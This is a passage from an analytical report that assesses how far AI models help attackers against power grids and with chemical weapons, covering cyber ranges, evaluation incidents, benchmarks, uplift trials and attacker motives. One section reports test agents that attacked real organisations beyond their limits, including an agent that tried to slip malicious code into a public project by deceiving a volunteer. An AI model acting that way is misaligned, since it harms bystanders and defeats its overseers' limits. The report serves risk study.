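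### From a test network to a real utility

A real power company may have staff who watch for intruders and remove them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen and Aguirre of the research organisation RAND, with two colleagues, argue that tests now need such defenders because simpler tests have become too easy for the models. But they also warn that tests with defenders cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might defeat a small utility's part-time security staff but fail against a large company's full-time team.

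An attacker who needs long-term access to many sites depends heavily on stealth, and Irregular's results suggest that AI systems are improving more slowly at stealth than at other skills. Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of its tests on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 per cent, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. These tests don't measure the chance of staying hidden in a real power company for months.

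If agents could get from the edge of a network to its controls in minutes, as one did in Booz Allen's laboratory, an attacker might not need to hide for months. The agents could start at every site on the same day and finish before defenders could warn each other. This would weaken the argument that a large attack is bound to be discovered during preparation. However, this scenario assumes that real utilities are as easy to get through as the laboratory was, and that the agents could work out what to do at each site without studying it first.

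Knowledge of the equipment may separate serious attacks from clumsy ones. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts against industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), once attackers reach the machinery, what matters is whether they understand it well enough to break it. In Booz Allen's test, the models identified unfamiliar devices and worked out how to operate them, which suggests that AI can supply part of this knowledge.

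Operating a device is still easier than predicting how the grid will respond. Because the rest of the grid reacts to any disturbance, the effect of an action at one site depends on conditions elsewhere. A model could check its progress on The Last Ones by seeing whether it had gained control of another computer. An attacker who wants a cascading blackout gets no such feedback until the attack begins, and by then it is too late to correct a wrong assumption about the grid.

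Mistakes also do an attacker more harm outside a test. A model on a range can keep failing until it runs out of tokens, while a failed attempt at a power company may alert staff, who can then warn others. But industrial controls are so sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands that even a failed attack can stop operations, as Yeniçağ points out. Mistakes are therefore a much bigger problem for an attacker who needs a hundred sites to fail together than for one who would be satisfied with any outage. AI agents that make mistakes could cause a local blackout by accident but be no use for causing a regional one.

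### Test agents that reached real organisations

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In the most serious one, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber evaluation compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

AISI had its own incident that month. It ran one cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert and has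 found no resulting harm.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Agents in some runs found and reused what earlier agents had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort. AISI had also given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and, in some runs, mistakenly made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. OpenAI says the instructions named certain systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

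These incidents weaken the claim that agents can only attack simulations. But neither involved a power company or industrial equipment, and AISI's agents failed when they met an alert person, which most of the ranges leave out. AISI warns, however, that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

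Later tests give mixed evidence on whether newer models behave better. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But according to AISI, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results can both be true because the tests covered different situations.

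The persistence that makes agents dangerous to bystanders could also make them unreliable for an attacker carrying out a long, coordinated plan. If someone were secretly preparing an operation against a hundred utilities, a single agent that ignored its limits and attacked an unrelated company could bring in investigators. AISI's security team noticed AISI's own agent because of unusual network traffic.

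The incidents also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations, though it had resumed most of its testing by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now restricts agents' internet access and monitors tests as they run. These changes make the tests safer but may make them less realistic, because a human attacker would have full internet access.

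### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Every skill in these tests is also useful to defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do. Researchers disagree about which side gains more.

At current prices, running costs may not matter much to either attackers or defenders, although the Center for a New American Security suggests in *Tipping the Scales* that high costs could favour attackers. AISI calculated that a full 100-million-token attempt on the range The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make one such attempt against each of 500 targets for $42,500. Neither model finished the range, and a real utility would be harder, but even at 100 times the price the total would be $4.25 million, which a state could easily afford. Defenders pay the same rates, so one simulated attack on each of the roughly 3,300 US utilities would cost about $280,000.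 Fixing the weaknesses found would cost the utilities more.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can study their own systems openly, and when a manufacturer fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. AISI says security teams have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Astra found flaws in Irregular's tests, and Irregular is reporting them so that the products' makers can fix them. An AI system also did well in a 48-hour contest that drew on the skills needed to investigate an industrial attack. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reached the top 10 at some point, among more than 1,000 teams. The researchers were assessing their own system, but the contest let them compare it with human teams, a comparison that many AI tests lack.

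Developers can also help defenders by giving them better access to models. In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Before that, many defenders had complained that the leading models often refused their requests. Safeguards cause this problem because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person plans to fix it or exploit it. If models refuse both, an attacker who finds a way around the refusals gains an advantage over a defender who follows the rules.

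The argument that AI favors defenders is much stronger for office computers than for the equipment that runs a grid. Suppose AI allows an attacker and a defender to find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker has only hours to use it if an office can install an update that night, but 60 days if grid engineers need that long to test the update and schedule an outage. In the grid's case, finding the flaw sooner has mostly helped the attacker.

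Power companies can still use AI to find their exposed systems and notice intruders sooner without changing the equipment. But they have limited time to prepare. AISI estimates that open-weight models reach the cyber skills of the leading closed models within four to seven months, which is long enough to update an office network but very short compared with the working life of control equipment.

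## Whether chemical knowledge from a model becomes a working weapon

A language model mainly supplies information, so it can make chemical weapons much easier to build only if a lack of information has been stopping people. Specialists disagree about whether it has. Nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial in chemistry to test this, so they argue from a computer-generated list of molecules, the record of a Japanese cult, written tests and an equivalent trial in biology.

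### 40,000 molecules that nobody made

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, how someone could misuse its software. The company's program, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina reversed that part of the scoring and directed the program towards substances resembling the nerve agent VX. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

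*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that the candidates included VX and many other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these nerve agents. The program also proposed many new molecules and predicted that they would be more toxic than the known agents. But the researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make them.

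The program found real weapons that were not in its training data, which is some reason to trust its predictions. The reason is weaker because the researchers had steered the program toward molecules like VX. A search for high scores also picks up harmless molecules that the scoring model wrongly rates as deadly. If the model made that mistake with one harmless molecule in a thousand, an invented rate, a program that considered 40 million harmless molecules would list 40,000 of them as weapons. The real share of false alarms is unknown, and outsiders would struggle to estimate it because the researchers left out some details and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Ekins has since asked whether the work should have been done at all.

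*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug discovery methods, seems right to conclude that the experiment showed only how easily someone can turn a drug design program towards toxicity and how many candidates it then proposes. The experiment did not show that any particular new molecule is toxic.

Even with an accurate list, most of the work would remain. Kosal, an expert interviewed in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, says there is a "huge gap" between predicting a useful molecule and actually making it and finding out how it behaves. Someone who wanted a weapon would also have to handle the substance safely until using it. Kosal adds that this is hard with known chemicals and harder with new ones, whose properties nobody has studied.

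Few attackers may need new molecules, either. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, point out that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents and have published part of that knowledge, so an attacker would find them easier to make than anything new. Most of these researchers work at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government institute that helps run the conference where Ekins's company presented its results. They still call the company's experiment a wake-up call and want scientists to keep watching the field. Experts in the Vienna survey similarly said that attackers prefer familiar methods.

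In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the chemist Jogalekar (2025) counters that novel chemicals could help someone get past controls on listed ones, because official lists change too slowly to keep up with software that can propose substitutes. Brackmann and colleagues note that any toxic chemical used as a weapon is illegal under the treaty, whether or not it is on a list. That matters for prosecutors and diplomats, but does little to alert a supplier who has never heard of the substance.

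Jogalekar overstates the 2022 result. He writes that "assuredly more than a few" of the molecules would be at least as toxic as VX and missing from the official lists, but the researchers had only predictions. Overall, he draws the much more modest conclusion that AI makes the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable", and he doesn't think this will necessarily lead to mass casualties.

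He also says that the public record of the past two decades contains no amateur attempt to make a nerve agent, "not for lack of chemistry know-how" but because the materials are scarce and closely watched. Although he is one of the more worried writers on the subject, he agrees that information was not the main obstacle. He claims that better information could weaken the main one, access to materials. That is possible in principle, but an alternative suggested by a computer is only a prediction until someone makes it work.

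Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes have shown "time and again" that ideas which look possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought new regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software helps to produce weapons. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process. Both can be right, because software can make it faster to generate candidates even if weapons projects usually fail at a later stage.

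### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved with money and scientists

The best historical test of these arguments is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that made the nerve agent sarin and used it in two deadly attacks. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that the cult began its public campaign of terror in Matsumoto in June 1994, when members attacked a neighbourhood because three judges hearing a lawsuit lived there. In March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

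Aum Shinrikyo failed in ten attempts to use biological weapons, despite having "considerable wealth and scientific expertise", in the words of a source quoted in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological programme as a failure and its chemical attacks as successes. The chemical work also went badly at times. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), uses accounts from key insiders to examine the cult's difficulties in both programmes.

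The number of victims in the Tokyo attack depends on which injuries are counted. Fox News' *Study* gives 13 killed and more than 6,000 injured. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) gives 12 dead, 54 severely injured and 980 moderately affected, with more than 5,000 people seeking medical care. On Byers's figures, 66 people died or were severely injured, so the most famous chemical attack by terrorists would only just pass California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. It would fall far short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

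People who doubt that AI will make much difference can point out that the cult had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet killed far fewer people than the Oklahoma City bombers did with a truck bomb. On this view, if a group like that struggled, a chatbot is unlikely to make one angry novice capable of mass murder.

The cult's clumsiness also supports the opposite reading. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum for the Center for a New American Security, concluded with his colleagues that even groups that seem marginal can succeed with persistence and luck. They also argued, as quoted by Fox News, that terrorists need time for trial and error, which carries risk. A model that explained each failure could shorten that period and leave the police less time to notice. This is an inference from a study that predates modern chatbots, but such help wouldn't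 depend on the model knowing any secret.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones, which makes it more informative than a single success or failure would be. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports. The difference might also reflect the abilities of the people in charge of each programme, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

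If Danzig is right, written instructions are more useful in chemistry than in biology, which gives the sceptics somewhat less reason for reassurance. But the cult's chemists evidently found what they needed in the early 1990s, before web search engines were in common use. A modern model might have saved them time without telling them much that they couldn't have learned elsewhere.

Danzig's claim applies only "if you're appropriately trained", so it doesn't cover people without that training, the case that matters most for current AI policy. Anthropic's CB-1 level, for example, concerns help for people with only basic technical backgrounds. Aum had scientists, so we can't tell from its record whether a model could replace one.

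The cult's attacks also led to some poor predictions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American figures expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, and calls the best-known of these forecasts notorious. The forecasters had seen one group overcome the technical obstacles, and they overestimated how often others would try or succeed. Anyone who expects AI to produce a wave of such attacks needs to explain why capability will matter more now than it did after 1995.

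### How much skill can be put into words

If making a chemical weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing, even perfect text from a model will not be enough for its user to make one.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this barrier is much weaker than most safety assessments assume. Their subject is biological weapons, but one of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use his case and earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses to work out what a technical project needs to succeed and which of those needs a language model can describe in words.

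They then questioned three models from 2024, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, about recreating a live virus. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that existing models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They argue that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a safety margin create a false sense of security.

The Norwegian case shows that written sources can be enough for some dangerous chemistry. It is weak evidence of how often they are enough, because it involves someone who succeeded. People who followed similar instructions and gave up, hurt themselves or produced something useless are much harder to find. An explosive also poses different problems after production than a toxic chemical does.

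Scholars disagree about how widely tacit knowledge matters. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes a study of Aum that suggests biological weapons need more tacit knowledge than chemical weapons, and that chemists might be able to develop weapons after reading the relevant documents. It also cites researchers who believe that tacit knowledge affects all scientific work. One of them, Collins, argues that people need it even to use a bread machine that comes with an instruction manual.

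The bread machine example supports both sides. Most people's first loaf is probably worse than their tenth, which supports Collins, but nearly everyone who keeps trying ends up with bread. A lack of tacit knowledge may therefore slow an attacker more than it prevents success, by causing failed attempts that waste materials and time. With a toxic chemical, a failed attempt can also kill the attacker.

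If Brent and McKelvey are right that a determined person can learn dangerous chemistry from written sources, as the Norwegian did without a chatbot, a model adds less than it seems to, because those sources already exist. If the essential skills can't be put into words, a model can't explain them either. AI would add the most in between, where an experienced chemist could explain what went wrong but no textbook covers it.

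Models are plausibly good at that kind of help, since a user can describe a problem or send a photograph and get a specific answer. To find out whether this works, researchers have to watch people use the answers. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, so their work can't show how many people would succeed by following it.

### Chemistry benchmarks

Most published evidence about models and chemistry is even further from the laboratory. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. One of the best known in this field is WMDP-Chemistry, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its creators chose four-option multiple-choice questions as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge that they would not publish.

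A raw score overstates even this kind of knowledge, because a model can guess. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is:

S = k + (1 − k) / 4

A model that scores 70 per cent would then be answering 60 per cent of the questions correctly without guessing. Real models can often rule out one or two options, so the true figure may be lower.

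Knowing the answers to test questions is also different from being able to do laboratory work. A multiple-choice question gives the model the problem and includes the correct answer among the options, while someone in a laboratory has to notice the problem and work out the possible solutions. A project requires many correct decisions in a row, and people can't correct a mistake if they don't recognise it or if it kills them.

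Benchmarks also leave out the user. Specialists write the questions in technical language, but readers treat the scores as a sign of how much a model would help a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that a beginner may not know which question to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. High scores might therefore predict how much a model helps experts much better than how much it helps novices.

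A low score on a multiple-choice benchmark is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't recognise the right answer among four is unlikely to explain it reliably to someone else. A benchmark can therefore help show that a weak model poses little risk, but today's leading models are too strong for this to be much use.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how little a developer can conclude from such tests. The lab assessed 18 models from American, Chinese and French companies. Its chemical test covered hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and how readily a model refused inappropriate requests. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, which calls for stronger safeguards. It said any further claim would require detailed study of actual threats.

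Tests need to score a model's chemical knowledge separately from its refusals. A model that has extensive chemical knowledge but refuses to share it is dangerous if someone removes its safeguards. Without that knowledge, a model isn't dangerous even if it answers every question. A test that combined knowledge and refusals into one score could rate both models as safe.

### Grading whole attack plans

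Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to measure something closer to a real plan. They published their method in July 2026 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The method specifies in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover, and how much better a plan must be before the improvement counts as "material uplift".

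The researchers recruited 527 non-experts across the four fields. Participants in the chemical part had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have a degree in one. They took the role of a lone attacker with a small budget who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. None carried out any part of a plan.

The participants in the chemical part of the study formed three groups of about 45. One group wrote plans with only a search engine. Another used an unreleased AI model from the start. The third wrote plans without the model, then revised them with its help on a second day. This design separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. Each plan's scores came from four to six ratings by specialists in chemistry or terrorist operations, who did not know which plans had involved AI.

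| What the researchers measured | Threshold | Result for chemical plans |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over plans made without the model | Statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans | Not met |
| Share of model-assisted work rated as having expert-level instruction | 10% | 69% |
| Share of model-assisted plans that involved technical instruction from the model | 70% | 97.8% |
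| Average estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 55% | 11% |
| Average estimated chance of causing mass casualties | 3% | 11% |

The first two rows suggest that good answers don't guarantee a better plan. Experts judged that the model often gave instruction as good as a specialist teacher's, but plans made with it were not materially better than plans made with a search engine. Of the four fields, only radiological weapons met the standard for material uplift, and Amazon retrained that model and tested it again before releasing it more widely.

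A finding of "no material uplift" still allows for some uplift. The model came close to the threshold when it helped people revise the operational side of their chemical plans, such as avoiding detection. The 10 per cent rule could also exclude important changes. The experts estimated some chances of success on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, where a gain has to be at least ten percentage points to count. A model that raised a novice's chance from 2 to 10 per cent would make success five times as likely but still fall below the threshold.

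The last two rows have a different weakness. They give estimates only for plans made with AI, so they measure danger rather than uplift. Gupta and colleagues took the thresholds from a database of 387 past chemical plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 214 of those cases and caused at least 100 casualties in 11.

About 5 per cent of the past plots that led to actual use caused 100 or more casualties. Yet the experts gave the model-assisted plans roughly the same chance of causing mass casualties as of delivering the weapon at all, which implies that delivery would almost always cause mass casualties. The difference is partly because every participant was aiming for 100 casualties, while many real plotters presumably wanted to poison only a few people. But experts who grade a plan on paper may also underestimate what goes wrong afterwards.

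Gupta and colleagues excluded participants with more training because such people may already have the necessary ability. But the experts in the Vienna study expected AI to be most useful to people with some chemistry background, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI would help that group. Participants also had six hours to write a first plan and four to revise it, while a real attacker could question a model for months.

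### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested beginners in a real laboratory rather than on paper. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The tasks used a harmless substitute. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

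The participants received goals but no training or instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered the trial's design and main measure before it began, and the people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 9.1 per cent, which would have looked like a benefit of nearly 40 per cent.

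So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. This suggested that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is sound, the true effect probably lies somewhere between reducing success by about a quarter and making it more than two and a half times as likely. A policymaker might relax if the lower figure were right but would want strong safeguards if the upper one were, and the trial doesn't show which is right.

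The interval suggests that a tenfold improvement for the average beginner at a typical task is very unlikely with mid-2025 models. The same analysis put the chance of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent.

The researchers estimated that beginners in the AI group were 1.32 times as likely as those in the internet group to complete all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If a factor of 1.4 had applied separately to each task, they would have been nearly three times as likely. Perhaps the gains did not multiply because AI helped much more with some tasks than with others. It seemed to help with growing cells, which 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the internet group managed. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

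People with AI generally got further through the procedures even when they didn't finish, and they did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might succeed in sixteen, so the low completion rates could understate how much AI would help a patient attacker. Or AI may mostly help people reach the step where they would have failed anyway.

The trial's results do not fully support either side of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half the internet group managed to grow cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. Assembling DNA depended more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about these, although such choices are the sort of problem they should be good at. Five people completed all the core tasks without AI, in at most 156 hours of laboratory time, which favours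 Brent and McKelvey's view that beginners can learn this work from public sources. But 144 of the 153 participants did not complete them all, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A technique is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph, which suggests that some tacit knowledge is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

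In a separate forecasting study, experts and skilled forecasters made a similar mistake. They predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks, which overestimated how well beginners in both groups would do and how much AI would help. This is a reason to be careful with any estimate of uplift that rests on expert judgement alone, including the grades in the Amazon study.

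More skilled users might have gotten more from the same models. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never sent a model an image. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not help. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

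### Why there is still no answer for chemistry

The effect of AI seems to shrink as tests get closer to practical work. Gupta and colleagues list earlier biology studies that support this. In one, 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. Results for written plans vary more. A RAND study with 15 teams and models from 2023 found no significant difference, while a small Anthropic trial in 2025 found that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of about 2.5. The laboratory trial's estimate was a factor of 1.4. These studies measured different things and used different models, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger.

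The biology trial could understate or overstate how much AI would help with chemistry. If Danzig is right that trained people can follow a chemical recipe, good instructions might be more useful in chemistry than in biology, and AI could help more than it did in the trial. But if good instructions were already easy to find, people without AI would also do better, and the difference between the groups could be smaller. A mistake with a nerve agent may also kill a beginner, who would usually just have to start again after a mistake with cells.

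The trial also left out much of what an attack requires. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a continuous project. Nobody had to hide what they were doing. Success in the trial therefore doesn't mean someone could have produced a dangerous virus alone, and it is even weaker evidence that someone could produce and use a toxic chemical.

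No comparable laboratory trial in chemistry seems to have been published by July 2026. Gupta and colleagues list three laboratory trials, all in biology, and the other two involved only eight and ten people. The only studies on their list that cover chemistry are their own study of written plans and a 2024 Anthropic trial that covered several kinds of weapon.

Researchers could run such a trial with harmless substances that require similar skills, much as Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. It would need many more people. Each group would need more than 300 members for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate with AI, if 6.6 per cent of the group without AI succeeded again. Including people with a year or two of chemistry training would also test the Vienna experts' prediction that they, rather than complete novices, have the most to gain.

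## Who would attempt such attacks and what recorded misuse shows

Many people and governments could cause much more harm than they do. An AI model that makes an attack possible therefore leads to one only if somebody wants that kind of harm and accepts the risk of trying. As a rough sum, the number of successful attacks in a year is:

A = N × w × s

Here *N* is the number of actors of a given kind, *w* is the share of them who try in a year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI mainly raises *s*. It could also raise *w*, since a group that had dismissed a weapon as too difficult might reconsider. Without AI, a few states may already have a good chance of blacking out a large region but almost never try, while potential lone attackers are far more numerous but have almost no chance of succeeding.

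### States and the threat of retaliation

A government might black out a rival's grid to hamper its armed forces or force concessions. It might use a toxic chemical to kill an exile or attack troops on a battlefield. For the strongest states, AI would mostly add speed and labour.

Fear of retaliation is the main thing that holds states back. The Washington Free Beacon argues that only America's most capable adversaries, such as China and Russia, could learn enough about the country's many utilities to cause a nationwide collapse, and that the United States can deter both. It credits the first Trump administration with scaring Russian leaders by leaking that US Cyber Command had got into Russia's grid. The effect of deterrence is hard to verify, because an attack that a government decides against leaves no public record.

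In simple terms, a government attacks if:

B > q × R

*B* is what the attacker expects to gain, *q* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and *R* is what the attacker would lose from retaliation. With invented values of 1 for *B* and 100 for *R*, even a 5 per cent chance of retaliation gives an expected loss of 5, which is more than the attacker would gain.

A government gains more from an attack during a war, because a blackout can help an army that is already fighting. R is also smaller, since it counts only the punishment that the government would otherwise escape. If the enemy is already bombing the attacker's country and could add only another 10 in punishment, the same 5 per cent chance gives an expected loss of 0.5, and the attack becomes worthwhile even if the gain is still 1. The blackouts in Ukraine fit this pattern, as does the one US forces reportedly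 caused in Venezuela. The attack on Poland in 2025 fits less well because Poland was not at war.

Deterrence can still work during a war, because an enemy that has spared a country's power stations can start bombing them. That country's government might prefer attacks that embarrass the enemy without provoking a much harsher response.

AI might also lower *q*. Investigators have often treated skill as a clue to an attacker's identity, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A state could then pass its work off as a criminal gang's, or a victim could mistake a gang for a state and retaliate against the wrong country. But investigators have other clues, such as methods and choice of targets, which Anthropic used to link one group in the report to Russian espionage.

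### The British power plant

On 23 August 2026, the Sunday Telegraph first reported that a cyberattack in July had shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the energy department as calling the plant "a small-scale energy generator".

The official statements quoted in the press confirm the incident but don't name a culprit. The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026) identifies the suspected attackers as CyberAv3ngers. The US government says the group is affiliated with the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian involvement is therefore plausible, but the only public evidence for it is press reports.

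No published account establishes that the attackers used AI. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) that "nothing has been released about how this happened". The Washington Free Beacon calls the intrusion relatively unsophisticated. If that's right, the attackers probably didn't need AI, although they could have used it to save time. The incident is therefore better evidence of attackers' motives than of how much AI helps them.

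The attackers' motive is unclear. The Telegraph suggested that they wanted to show what they could do, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*. A British government source called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Britain was letting the United States use British bases for what both countries called defensive operations against Iran, and the Revolutionary Guards had declared any base used against Iran a legitimate target. At about the same time, cyberattacks hit water facilities in 12 American states and caused flooding in some places. US government sources told reporters they believed those attacks came from Tehran.

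The Washington Free Beacon concludes that the threat of retaliation is not fully protecting the United States and its allies from Iran. If the attributions are correct, that conclusion is fair, but they don't explain why the attackers chose such a small plant. The attackers may have been able to hit a bigger one and held back for fear of the response, or the small plant may have been the best they could manage. AI would make a large difference only in the second case, because in the first the attackers could already do more and chose not to.

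### Criminal groups

Criminals mostly want money, and a regional blackout is a poor way to get it. The outage would stop many victims from paying and bring in intelligence agencies as well as the police. A chemical attack would be even less useful to them, except perhaps as a threat in an extortion attempt.

Criminals can still cause serious disruption while trying to make money. In May 2021 hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried roughly 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the fuel stopped flowing until the hackers received a ransom. The Washington Free Beacon cites the case as an example of criminals shutting down important assets. A gang could also shut down part of a power company without intending to cause a blackout.

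Criminals often lack labour, and AI agents can supply a lot of it. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Another criminal group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating one method with small adjustments.

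This looks like the beginning of the operational capacity that a catastrophic grid attack would require. But these groups were stealing data from online services, where the same approach works on many targets. They didn't have to learn how 30 different power facilities behave or make them all fail at the same time. In the case closest to the grid, intruders who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports the claim but doesn't say they ever did it.

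Criminals who would never attack a grid themselves could also sell tools to a terrorist group or state that wants a blackout. They wouldn't have to share the buyer's aims, or even know them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a seller with only basic coding skills who used AI to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

### Terrorist organisations and lone attackers

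Terrorist organisations want to cause fear and attract attention, but they also risk losing supporters, money and safe havens. CSIS notes that mistakes can alienate supporters and invite retaliation from the state. A chemical attack fits their aims better than a blackout, which the public might at first take for an accident. But few groups that wanted a chemical weapon have obtained one. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s without ever demonstrating a serious capability.

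AI might help these groups retain expertise when their experts die. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State's car bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. A chatbot could preserve some of such engineers' written knowledge, but not their practical skill. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst-case scenarios more severe, but only moderately increases the severity of likelier ones. They also warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

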